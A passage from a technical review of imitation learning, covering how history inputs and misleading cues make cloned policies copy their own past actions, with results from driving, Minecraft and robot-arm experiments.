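Engineers often give a policy a longer history because it may be able to infer a hidden fact from more observations. Swamy and colleagues prove that this can work if the learner trains in situations it reaches itself. They measure how far the learner's average reward per step falls below the demonstrator's. As runs get longer, this gap is at most the learner's long-run error multiplied by a constant for how hard mistakes are to recover from, so early mistakes don't affect the bound. For behaviour cloning, the corresponding bound is the sum of the errors at every step, including the early ones, when the learner had the least information. They also prove that the gap is about that large on some problems.

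Evidence about the hidden fact has to accumulate across observations. If the fact changes at every step and each value shows in the observations only once, a longer history doesn't help any learner.

Swamy and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that had to hold a target speed. The expert saw the target, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the cloned policy the last five steps of history lowered its reward. With the same history, DAgger's reward didn't fall sharply, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better than it did without the history. The results were similar on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where the learner saw the target only from step 200. Swamy and colleagues attribute the cloned policy's lower reward to its repeating past actions. But each result comes from only four runs, and a lower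 reward alone doesn't show that the policy was repeating itself.

### Disturbances that the demonstrator didn't choose

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) divides influences hidden from the agent into those the expert can see and those the expert can't. A leak that the player knows about is worth inferring from history because it explains what the player was trying to do. There is no such reason to infer a gust of wind that pushes a drone off course, since the agent shouldn't learn to reproduce the wind's effects.

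Swamy and colleagues, in their work on correlated noise, give the example of a pilot who tries to fly a drone straight on a windy day. An invented version shows what extra history does here. Let s be the drone's distance from the line, a its recorded movement and u the gusts, which are independent and have variance 1. The pilot tries to correct half the distance at each step, and every gust lasts for two steps:

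s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t), where a(t) = −0.5·s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1)

As with the sticking joystick, the same disturbance affects both the position and the recorded movement, so the recorded corrections look weaker than the pilot intended. The table compares the pilot's rule with the best linear rules a learner could fit to unlimited recordings. The last column shows the root-mean-square distance when the drone follows each rule in the same wind.

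| Rule | Squared error on recordings | Distance from the line in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's intention: −0.5·s | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Cloned from position: −0.25·s | 1.75 | 2.8 |
| Cloned from position and previous action: −0.36·s + 0.43·(previous action) | 1.43 | 3.1 |

Ranking the three rules by offline error puts them in exactly the wrong order. When the previous action is an input, the policy repeats 43 percent of its last movement, although the pilot never meant to repeat anything. This policy drifts further from the line than the pilot did, so unlike the habitual presser, it amplifies what it copied.

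Swamy and colleagues still use history, but as an instrument rather than as an input to the policy. The gust that distorts the drone's present position and action had not yet affected its position one step earlier, so that earlier position can serve as the instrument. In this example, dividing the earlier position's covariance with the action by its covariance with the present position gives −1.5/3 = −0.5, which is the pilot's real rule. If the gusts last longer, the instrument has to come from further back, where it predicts the present position less well. The method also assumes that the noise is added to the intended action.

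### When the sensors change

History that helps during training can also mislead the policy afterward. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider a driver who brakes according to the car's speed and how slippery the road was a moment ago. The recording contains only a noisy measurement of slipperiness, such as wheel slip. Including this measurement usually helps as long as conditions stay the same. But the policy also learns how that particular sensor behaves, and the sensor in another car may behave differently.

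One set of simulations compared two cloned policies. The first received only the present state, and its performance dropped when the environment's dynamics changed. The second also received the previous state and the noisy measurement, and its performance dropped when the measurement process changed.

The proposed method, CausIL, uses the previous state and the measurement only during training. It estimates which action the expert would take most often if someone set the present state, averaged over the hidden conditions in the whole population. This requires both signals to be informative enough to distinguish the hidden conditions. CausIL remained stable under both changes and in a test that combined real intensive-care records with simulated treatment decisions.

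The resulting policy doesn't adapt to hidden conditions, even when history would reveal them. It would never pump on the boats, because 99 percent of them are dry. Also, the noisy inputs in these experiments were measurements and earlier states rather than the agent's own actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about habits.

### Deferring to the demonstrator when uncertain

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that can hand control to the demonstrator at any step. The imitator has a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following, each with a weight. It updates the weights only after steps on which the demonstrator chose the action, so its own actions never count as evidence about the demonstrator.

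At each step, the imitator considers only the leading candidates. A candidate qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all candidates ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate assigns to that action. If the leading candidates' probabilities differ, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands over control with the remaining probability.

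Suppose the demonstrator is either a habitual presser or an ordinary one, with starting weights of 1 and 99 percent respectively, and α is 0.00001. Across the two kinds, the lowest probability is 0.001 for pressing and 0.1 for not pressing, so the imitator at first hands over on about 90 percent of steps. If the demonstrator is an ordinary presser, four handovers without a press are enough to rule out the habitual one. The imitator then acts alone and presses on 0.1 percent of steps. If the imitator itself presses along the way, the weights don't change.

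As long as the true policy is among the leading candidates, the imitator's total chance of taking any action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, where θ here is the probability of a handover. Since θ is at most 1, if the demonstrator would press with a chance of 0.1 percent, the imitator's total chance of pressing is at most 0.2 percent. The true policy remains a leading candidate throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. For w = 0.01, this bound is 99.9 percent.

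Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of whole events, such as a long run of presses. If an event has probability p over t steps when the demonstrator acts throughout, the chance that it happens under the imitator while the true policy remains a leading candidate is at most

t²s / [log(t²s/(27p)) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s)^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³

Here s = |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12), and |A| is the number of possible actions. The bound approaches zero as p does, but only as fast as a power of log p. For 1,000 steps of the key example with w = 0.01, it falls below 1 only when p is less than about 1 in 10 to the power of 73 million. Even with w = 0.5 and α = 0.1, p must be below about 1 in 10 to the power of 2,142. The theorem establishes that very unlikely events stay unlikely as p approaches zero, but the bound on each step is far more informative for an ordinary rare action.

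The method did much better in a small simulation than this bound suggests. An imitator with about half a million candidate policies stood in for a travel agent who picked restaurants for three demanding clients. No client quit in any of the 20 runs of 32,768 steps each. The imitator handed over to the agent about 487 times per run, or on about 4 percent of the steps when a client wanted a recommendation.

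The guarantees assume that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list, an assumption Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but w is unknown and they have no general method for estimating it. The limits on events also require that the environment and the demonstrator react the same way to an action regardless of who took it.

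The demonstrator has to stay available indefinitely, although handovers become rarer. The proven limit on handovers grows with the cube of 1/α. If α is set in proportion to w, the limit grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. An imitator can keep a weight for each of half a million candidates, but not for every possible setting of a large neural network. Because the demonstrator is the standard, the imitator also learns the demonstrator's stray key presses and makes them at about the same rate.

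## Controlled experiments that plant a misleading cue

When experimenters add a cue to the demonstrations, they know that the demonstrator never used it, so a learner that relies on it is making a mistake. De Haan and colleagues used the previous action as the cue. They trained the same network on the same demonstrations, with and without the cue, and compared how well the resulting policies did the task.

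### The previous action as an extra input

The experiments used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, the one-legged robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong (table tennis), Enduro (a car race) and UpNDown (a drive through traffic in a buggy that can jump). The demonstrators were programs that had learned each task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), so the recordings contained no human slips or pauses.

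In de Haan and colleagues' "confounded" version, the learner's input included the previous action. This added one number to the input in MountainCar and three in Hopper, which has several joints to control. The learner had no indication of which inputs these were. The comparison version, called "original", had random noise in place of these numbers, so both learners had the same number of inputs. In the Atari games, the learner received two consecutive frames. The confounded version showed the previous action as a small white number in the corner of the picture, while the original version had no number.

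All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but their rewards were very different. The paper reports these rewards as curves averaged over five runs, not as figures. With the original inputs, the reward approached the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew. With the previous action added, the learner needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had both lower validation loss and lower reward, so choosing between the two policies by validation loss would have selected the worse player.

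The Pong comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the original frames had no number, whereas a closer control would have had a random one. But a meaningless number would hardly have lowered the validation loss, so the network was almost certainly using the number it was given. Two consecutive frames also show which way the paddle has just moved, so the learner with the original frames could in principle have inferred the previous action, though with more difficulty. The harm therefore seems to depend on how easily a network can extract the cue, and not just on whether the input contains it.

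The size of the effect also depends on the training, since Spencer and colleagues didn't find it in MountainCar with their own set-up. De Haan and colleagues measured only the total reward, so their results don't show whether a confounded policy started its actions too rarely, held them too long or took them at the wrong moments.

### Searching for the real causes

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is the one outlined earlier, a single network that works with any subset of its inputs, followed by a search for the right subset. For n inputs, they write G for a list of n ones and zeros, where a one means that the policy may use that input. The network f then gives one policy for each G:

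π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which here sets the forbidden inputs to zero. The network also receives G itself, which distinguishes a forbidden input from one that happens to be zero. During training, G varies at random, and the network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the remaining inputs. Afterwards, an engineer can switch policies by changing G, without retraining. MountainCar has three inputs (position, speed and the previous action), so G has eight possible settings. The correct setting allows only position and speed.

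The learner can choose among the settings using trial runs. It picks a G, acts for an episode and records the total reward. A linear regression then weights each input by how much better the episodes went when the policy could use it. The learner draws the next G at random, favouring inputs with high weights, and repeats the procedure. At the end, the policy keeps the inputs with positive weights.

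In the other method, the learner acts with a mixture of its policies, collects the situations in which they disagree most, and asks the demonstrator what to do there. The settings of G that predict the answers best get the highest scores.

Both methods found the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper. With trial runs, the reward came close to that of the original version after tens of episodes. Querying the demonstrator closed only part of the gap, but it took fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

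The number of candidate sets doubles with every input, so Hopper's 14 inputs give 16,384 sets. For the Atari games, where single pixels aren't meaningful causes, de Haan and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress each picture into a short list of numbers. Pong and Enduro needed 30 numbers, which makes about a billion sets, and UpNDown needed 50, which makes about 10^15. No one could run an episode for each set. The regression avoids this by estimating one weight per input, so Pong requires only 30 weights. This assumes that each input adds the same amount to the reward whichever other inputs the policy has. An input that helps in combination with another, but does harm without it, could get the wrong weight.

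The search also needs inputs that separate the causes from the cue. To test this, de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar inputs by a fixed random rotation, so that each contained some of the position, the speed and the previous action. A policy loses a point for every step it takes in this task, so scores closer to zero are better. After 30 trial runs, the score was −145 with mixed inputs and −137 with separate ones. After 20 queries, it was −165 with mixed inputs and −140 with separate ones. Compressing a picture into numbers does not guarantee that those numbers will separate the causes from the cue.

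Even so, trial runs worked fairly well in the Atari games. Compression alone lowered the reward somewhat, but the search recovered all of the remaining loss in Pong and UpNDown and a significant part of it in Enduro. In Pong, de Haan and colleagues checked what the method had discarded by replacing the rejected numbers with random ones and turning the result back into a picture. The ball and paddles stayed in place while the printed digit changed. Queries to the demonstrator didn't work in these games, which they attribute to agreement with the demonstrator being an imperfect stand-in for reward.

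But trial runs make this a different problem from behaviour cloning. They need a reward for each episode and an environment where failure is acceptable, and an engineer with both could also use reinforcement learning.

### A cue that comes with the history

Because a planted cue is the only thing that differs between two learners, an experimenter can attribute the lost reward to it. But the experiment doesn't show how often natural recordings contain an equally harmful cue. In MountainCar and Hopper, the planted action was exact, separate from the other inputs and never useful. In natural recordings, traces of the previous action are usually spread over the whole input and mixed with things the policy needs. For example, a driver's next action depends on how fast the car ahead is moving. The policy needs at least two pictures in a row to work out that speed, but those pictures also show whether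 the driver was just braking.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues studied this mixed case in six simulated robot tasks. They gave the learner only the joint positions, while the demonstrators, again trained by reinforcement learning, had the full information. A learner that receives the last two sets of positions can work out the missing speeds, but also the previous action. The experimenters therefore created the need for history but did not add the cue, which was already present in the history.

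To test whether a policy was copying its own earlier actions, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each of the policy's actions from only the previous nine. They did the same for the demonstrator's actions. A policy that repeats itself more than the demonstrator should be easier to predict, and the cloned policy was easier to predict in all six tasks. The second column of the table gives the demonstrator's prediction error divided by the cloned policy's, for every task except Ant.

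| Task | Ratio of prediction errors | Demonstrator's reward | Cloned from two observations | Cloned from one observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | 1,336 | 820 | −38 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | −10 | −64 | −79 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 2,428 | 592 | 363 |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 1,780 | 293 | 275 |
| Humanoid | 38.5 | 4,963 | 565 | 587 |

The policies with the most predictable actions did worst. Leaving out Reacher, whose rewards are negative, the policy with two observations earned 61, 24, 16 and 11 percent of the demonstrator's reward as the ratio rose down the table. Wen and colleagues report an inverse relation between the ratio and performance across all the tasks.

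This is a correlation across a handful of tasks that also differ in difficulty, and the measure captures more than copying. A robot's actions are also predictable when it has a very regular stride, or when it has fallen over and lies still, in which case the repetition would be a result of the failure. For Walker2d, however, a series of pictures shows that the right knee stays extended when it should bend, and that the robot then falls. Some HalfCheetah policies never started to move from rest, the same failure to begin an action that the brake-light rule produces.

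The second observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, including Ant, where it rose from 1,300 to 1,750. It lowered the reward only in Humanoid, and by less than the variation between training runs. De Haan and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra information made the policy worse. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, copying seems to have limited the benefit of the second observation without cancelling it. History was more harmful when they used a recurrent network, which reads observations one after another and keeps a memory of them. This network did worse than the single-observation policy in Ant, Humanoid and Walker2d, and its reward in Ant was −311.

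Offline error was a poor guide to performance here too, most clearly in Hopper. The policy cloned from two observations predicted the demonstrator's next action with a squared error of 0.00089 and scored 293. A policy that Wen and colleagues had trained to discard surplus information about the previous action had an error of 0.0095, more than ten times as large, but scored 683. They also trained a small network to recover the previous action. Its error was 0.005 when given only the next action, and 0.00038 when also given the ordinary cloned policy's internal features. The ordinary policy had evidently retained precise information about the previous action, although this doesn't show that it used that information.

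These tasks were also a harder test for the search over causes. With 100 trial runs, the method from de Haan and colleagues earned less on average than plain cloning in all four tasks where it could run. It earned 145 in Hopper and 474 in Walker2d, for example. Ant and Humanoid had too many inputs for it. Wen and colleagues blame the step meant to separate the inputs into independent factors. They were promoting a rival method, but Dinesh Jayaraman co-wrote both papers, so the comparison probably wasn't careless.

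### Human-like demonstrations without limit

All these learners had a limited number of demonstrations, so it is unclear whether more data would have fixed the problem. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, removed the limit with OCBench, a collection of 28 simulated tasks for a robot arm. A script demonstrates each task by choosing random waypoints, grasps and speeds, then following a smooth curve through the waypoints, occasionally making a mistake and recovering. Like a person's movements, the script's movements depend on a plan made earlier and follow a narrow range of paths. One graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps per second, so a policy can train on a stream of new demonstrations. By default, 25,000 fresh episodes replace the old ones after every 100,000 training steps.

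Park and Levine compared two kinds of policy on a one-block task and a one-disk Tower of Hanoi. One kind chose a new action at every step from the current state alone. The other predicted a chunk of 25 actions, or half a second of movement, and carried them all out before observing the state again. The policies that chose at every step failed almost completely, even with the stream of fresh data, while those that used chunks succeeded. In a separate benchmark with 10,000 fixed demonstrations of the block task, policies with chunks succeeded in 88 to 90 percent of trials, about as often as the script.

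This is not obviously the copycat problem, because a policy that receives only the current state has no past actions to copy. The state of a moving arm may contain some trace of them, though.

One possible explanation is that mistakes accumulate. A policy that decides at every step makes 25 times as many decisions as one that uses chunks of 25 actions, and each decision is another chance to leave the demonstrator's path. Park and Levine tested this with a policy that still decided at every step but was given a state from zero to nine steps earlier, with the delay chosen at random. If accumulated mistakes were the explanation, this policy should have failed too. It did well, though not as well as the policy with chunks. Lazzati and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with human demonstrations. The number of decisions alone therefore doesn't explain the failure.

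Another explanation is that a policy without memory can't follow a plan. From the same arm position, the script may go left in one episode and right in another, depending on the plan it drew. A policy that sees only the current position can learn how common each movement is, but it can't stick to the one it has begun. The learner of the model key had the same difficulty when it didn't receive the previous action. To test this explanation, Park and Levine made the script draw a new plan at every step, so there was no earlier plan to remember. The gap between the two kinds of policy narrowed but didn't close. They conclude that accumulated mistakes and missing memory may both contribute.

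Giving a policy past states can make it worse at the task, even though they supply memory it may have been missing. Park and Levine gave their policies the previous 24 states as well as the present one. These policies fitted the demonstrations better, with a lower training loss and a smaller error in the predicted actions, but could still perform worse. Overfitting can't explain this, because the demonstrations kept changing throughout training. De Haan and colleagues saw the same pattern in Pong.

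Park and Levine consider two reasons but don't decide between them. The policy may be copying its previous action, or a larger input may create more ways for the situations in use to differ from those in training. Measuring how well the policy's earlier actions predict its later ones, as Wen and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these explanations, because a larger input alone should not make a policy repeat itself.

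OCBench shows that recording more of the same demonstrator isn't always enough to cure the copycat problem. It doesn't refute the claim by Spencer and colleagues that unlimited data would, because it may not meet their conditions on coverage and network size. The stream keeps supplying the script's own movements, which stay within a narrow range that a struggling learner soon leaves. The networks in the history experiment may also have been too small, since the success rate of policies with action chunks kept rising up to about half a billion parameters.

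In another OCBench experiment, Park and Levine changed only the scale of the inputs, for example by multiplying all position coordinates by 10 or 0.1. Every version contained the same information and the offline errors were almost identical, but the success rates differed substantially. The error was more informative when they measured it in situations the policy reached by itself, using the script's actions there as the reference. In a further experiment, the validation loss rose during much of the training while the success rate held steady or improved, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have produced a much worse policy.

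OCBench is a simulation, and Park and Levine say its scripts don't perfectly mimic people. Most of their results average only two training runs. They also used camera images to repeat the comparison between chunks and step-by-step decisions, and found a similar gap. The gap was much smaller in two older benchmarks whose demonstrations came from other scripts or trained programs. This is some evidence that how the demonstrator moves matters, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

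### Varying the share of a rare action

None of these experiments varied how often a rare action occurs in the demonstrations. A direct test of amplification would take several sets of demonstrations that differ only in the frequency of one action, such as a stray key press or a mistaken movement, train a policy on each set, and measure how often the policy takes that action.

OCBench has most of what such a test needs. Users can adjust the probability that the script makes a mistake, and the recordings mark the stretches in which it made a high-level mistake. But Park and Levine report no experiment that varies this probability, and no other experiment of this design has turned up, so the direct test appears to be missing.

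Some results come close to this. Cowling's comparison of trimmed and untrimmed pauses varied the amount of an incidental behaviour, but only at two levels, and idle frames were not rare in the untrimmed data. Parekh and colleagues varied the share of a behaviour that the task required, and they measured success rather than the behaviour's frequency. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) deals with demonstrators' mistakes directly, but it models each demonstrated action as the ideal action plus random noise. That model suits slight oversteering, but it fits a stray key press less well, because the key press is a different kind of action and may last several steps.

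OCBench's switch puzzles come closest to a study of mistakes. The robot must press buttons until they are all the same colour, and the demonstrations are deliberately poor. On a fixed three-by-three board, the demonstration script succeeded in 11 percent of episodes, and the cloned policies in 16 to 21 percent. Much of that improvement could come from the selection of training data, because Park and Levine by default train only on successful episodes. The success rate also doesn't measure how many wrong buttons a policy pressed, so it is unclear whether the policies made fewer of the script's mistakes.

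A direct test would have to separate two ways of making an action more common. The player in the two-state model holds the key 0.5 percent of the time. An experimenter could raise that to 5 percent either by making presses about ten times as frequent, with each still lasting five steps on average, or by keeping them as infrequent as before and making each last 53 steps. The earlier logit formula, fitted to these recordings without any visual evidence, gives the previous action a weight of 5.9 in the first case and 10.9 in the second. A larger weight means a wider band of hysteresis, so demonstrations in which the key is held for the same share of the time could produce agents with very different habits.

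The test would also need long runs. Estimating the rate at which an agent starts presses to within about 10 percent requires roughly 100 presses. At the player's original rate, that takes about 100,000 steps, or 2.8 hours at ten steps a second, for each trained policy and each level of the share. Runs of this length are a considerable burden with a real robot, but much less so in a fast simulator.

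## What driving, game and robot agents did when they ran

Without such a test, the evidence has to come from agents that engineers trained for another purpose and then ran. The engineers' reports mostly count collisions, finished routes or kills. Few record when an action started or how long it lasted, so a bad result could often come from a habit or from a more ordinary fault, such as a network failing to recognise a kerb.

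### A car that could see where it had been

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy to drive a car in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's navigation system. The policy received the view through the windscreen and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians that another network inferred from that view. It chose among nine actions, each combining left, straight or right with fast, slow or stop. Some versions of the overhead picture also showed the car's recent positions, and others showed a road map.

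The team ran each version in eight places that were not in the recordings, ten times each. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over for a while and the team counted an intervention.

| Top of the overhead picture | Added to the picture | Offline loss | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | Nothing | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
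| Direction of travel | Road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 4.12 |
| Direction of travel | Past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North | Nothing | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North | Road map | 0.975 | 213.79 | 3.46 |
| North | Past positions | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Wang and colleagues call the offline figure perplexity, but a true perplexity is never below 1, and their description fits the average of −log π. If so, adding past positions raised the probability that the policy typically gave to the demonstrator's action from 37 to 43 percent in the direction-of-travel version. But the car drove only a little over half as far between interventions and collided almost twice as often. The distances have no stated unit, and the first row's 1.30 interventions per 100 metres would put interventions about 77 metres apart, so the distances are best used only to compare the rows.

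The road map works as a rough control. Drawing it into the picture shortened the distance by 19 percent in one view and 9 percent in the other, so any extra layer may do some harm. The past positions shortened it by 46 and 59 percent, and they were the only addition that improved the offline result. (Wang and colleagues write that the map improved it too, but their own figures go slightly the other way.)

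Every version received the same camera image and the same detected vehicles, so poor perception can't explain the gap. The team also disturbed the demonstrator's driving every 30 seconds and recorded how it got back on course, which makes missing recovery data a weaker explanation than usual. The added history contained positions rather than actions, but positions over time still show the car's recent speed and direction of turning. Wang and colleagues attributed the failure to behaviour cloning overfitting to the demonstrator's situations.

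We don't know what the cars with a history did wrong, though, because no one measured how often they braked, how long they held a turn, or whether they did either at the wrong moment. The comparison shows that history can improve imitation offline and make driving worse, but a habit is only one possible explanation.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault whose duration can be measured. Codevilla and colleagues trained a driving policy in CARLA, a driving simulator, on recordings of a program with full access to the simulator's state. The policy received one camera image, the car's current speed and a route command such as "turn left". It didn't receive a list of past actions, but the car's speed reflects them. Codevilla and colleagues included speed because a policy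 needs it to learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a different speed.

When the demonstrator's car was stopped at a red light, it was nearly always still stopped one frame later. If a stop lasts 20 seconds at ten frames a second, "no throttle" is correct on 199 of the 200 frames. A network can therefore learn to apply no throttle whenever the car's speed is zero, and a car that follows this rule stays stopped. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. It is the same error as in the brake-light example, except that the misleading cue is the car's speed.

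They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without any use of the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before its time ran out. The share of such episodes rose with the amount of training data, which ranged from 2 to 100 hours. A fuller breakdown gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a time-out, a category that includes stalls:

| Where the car drove | Empty streets, 10 h of data | Empty streets, 100 h | Regular traffic, 10 h | Regular traffic, 100 h |
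|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| New weather | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New town | 12.7 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| New town and new weather | 4.0 | 42.0 | 6.0 | 28.0 |

The large increase appears only where the town and the weather were both new. In the new town under familiar weather, ten times as much data meant slightly fewer time-outs. These figures average three runs of the benchmark, but an unlucky training run could still distort them. Two networks trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds drove quite differently. One had more collisions, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. However, Codevilla and colleagues also counted stalls over four training runs for each amount of data, without the usual pre-training on photographs, and again found more stalls with more data. The trend is therefore probably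 real, though it may be much less general than the single jump from 4 to 42 percent suggests.

The stalled cars don't start again, and they also stop in the wrong situations. On empty streets, the only reason to wait is a traffic light, but the car trained on 100 hours of data often ran red lights. In the new town and weather, its rate of red-light violations was 78 percent, compared with 64 percent for the car trained on 10 hours. The published counts don't include how often the cars stopped.

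Perception probably plays a part. In its training town, the network with 100 hours of data had the same speed input but timed out in only 2.3 percent of episodes on empty streets, so a speed reading of zero isn't enough to keep the car stopped. In terms of the logit formula for the model key, an unfamiliar street gives the network little usable evidence, so the term for the car's own state determines the action. In addition, the recordings showed how to return to the lane but not how to set off again after a pointless stop, because the noise that Codevilla and colleagues describe disturbed only the demonstrator's steering.

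As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. In the new town and weather, success rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic, and some cars still stalled.

### Planners that barely need their cameras

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues examined several planners trained on recordings of real drivers and found a similar dependence on speed. These planners turn camera images into a path for the next three seconds. The usual test on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, measures how far this path is from the one the human driver took.

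Li and colleagues built a small network that used no cameras. It received the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command, and its paths were off by 0.35 metres on average. UniAD and VAD, two well-known planners that use cameras, were off by 0.46 and 0.37 metres when they also received the car's own motion, and by 1.03 and 1.25 metres when they didn't. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres, partly because 73.9 percent of the nuScenes dataset is straight driving.

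The team then replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones. The planner could no longer detect anything around the car, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When the team kept the original images and set the speed reading to zero, VAD planned to stay almost where it was, and the error rose to 6.16 metres. With a speed reading of 100 metres per second, the error was 208 metres.

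Even a good planner has to depend heavily on speed, because a car moving at 10 metres per second will be roughly ten metres further on after a second whatever the cameras show. The small effect of blank images is harder to justify. Li and colleagues tested predictions on recordings, in which a planner's path never becomes the car's next position, so they could not observe whether the planner would overuse an action, stop for too long or take a wrong turn. Their finding may help explain the inertia problem, because a planner that reacts to a speed of zero by planning to stand still could keep a stopped car where it is.

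Driving research in 2025 and 2026 still treats the problem as open. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) warns that a planner "driving by inertia" could produce a fatal path when an obstacle suddenly appears in front of a fast car, but its main results are again offline scores on nuScenes. *CausalVAD* (2026) repeats the test with speed readings of zero and 100 metres per second, and presents its planner's robustness as a sign that the planner checks the reading against the camera images. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a policy can still drive competitively using only its own motion and navigation data.

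*End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) reports a closer match to Wang and colleagues' result. In its system, where a car follows another vehicle, combining features from several camera frames led the network to learn a policy unfit for closed-loop use. The paper credits LeCun and colleagues with first reporting this effect and with the remedy of using a single frame, which it says is still the preferred solution.

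### How long recent driving models stand still

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of its time a car spends stuck, which none of the papers above does. It covers eight driving models on the 220 simulated routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA. It divides each run into seconds and counts a second as stationary if the speed stayed at or below 0.1 metres per second.

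| Model | Time standing still | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6% | 17.9% |
| UniAD | 45.7% | 11.0% |
| SimLingo | 32.2% | 71.2% |
| CaRL | 24.8% | 57.3% |
| Orion | 23.1% | 51.1% |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4% | 91.2% |
| TFv6 | 19.8% | 85.9% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1% | 70.0% |

PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules and has access to the simulator's state, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image. It stood still 20 percent of the time and succeeded on more routes than any other model, so that share is a reasonable guess at how much waiting these routes require. VAD and UniAD stood still for more than twice that share. But SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 70 percent of routes while standing still only 7 percent of the time, so the routes can't require a very precise amount of waiting.

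The share of time a car spends stopped doesn't distinguish many short stops from one that never ends. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues report that the weaker models tend to get stuck early and then stay put, which suggests long stops rather than frequent ones. They didn't test whether the models were continuing their own earlier behaviour. A car could also stand still because it has hit something or is lost. Even after a repair to the route signals, VAD's next target was behind the car in 12.7 percent of frames because the car had left its path.

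Such stalls raised the benchmark's own comfort score. A stationary car never brakes or swerves, and errors in the calculation marked nearly all real driving as uncomfortable. The score therefore mostly tracked time spent standing still, with a correlation of 0.97 across the eight models. VAD and UniAD had the highest comfort scores.

The main driving score can also hide a lack of response. On a subset of ten routes, a program that ignored every sensor, held a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next point on the route scored 48.6. Under the standard set-up, which often replaced the model's steering with its own, UniAD scored 53.4 and VAD 52.4. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues stopped this replacement, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. The test set-up can therefore be part of the reason a car gets stuck or goes the wrong way, and two models with nearly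 equal scores may have very different faults.

### Frames in which nothing happens

People playing a game or guiding a robot arm sometimes stop acting for no reason related to the task, unlike a driver waiting at a red light. The idle frames this leaves are the closest example in real recordings of an incidental input that becomes a habit.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining*, cloned Minecraft players from a very large collection of online videos. The agent received the screen image but no record of its own key presses. In 35 percent of all human actions, the most common kind, the player touched neither the keyboard nor the mouse. The player might have been waiting for something in the game to finish or getting a glass of water. Early cloned agents frequently did nothing more than 95 percent of the time.

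Under the two-state model, if the agent started idle spells as readily as the players did, its spells would have to last about 35 times as long as theirs to fill 95 percent of the time instead of 35 percent. Only the share of idle time is known, so the agent may instead have started spells much more readily, or the excess may come from both frequency and duration.

Baker and colleagues responded by removing idle frames from the training data. They compared no filtering with rules that dropped idle frames after 1, 3 or 21 in a row. Agents generally crafted more items with filtering, and the three-frame rule did slightly better than the other two. This is consistent with the idea that some waiting is useful, but the number of items crafted doesn't show how much idling was left or whether the remaining pauses came at sensible moments. A weak agent may also do nothing because it has wandered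 into a place where it has no better prediction.

Robot arms show the same behavior. In *OpenVLA*, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) introduced a large model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a movement. For experiments on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, they removed every demonstrated step in which the arm barely moved and the gripper didn't change. They considered this essential because a policy trained on those steps learned to reproduce them and then froze indefinitely in certain positions.

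OpenVLA chooses its movement from the current image, not from past actions, so the image presumably keeps the arm frozen, as it did with Cowling's arm. This is a failure to release, and it occurs in the wrong place whenever the task isn't finished. Poor perception is a less plausible explanation here than in the new CARLA town, because the remedy was to remove the idle steps. However, Kim and colleagues don't report how often the arm froze with and without those steps.

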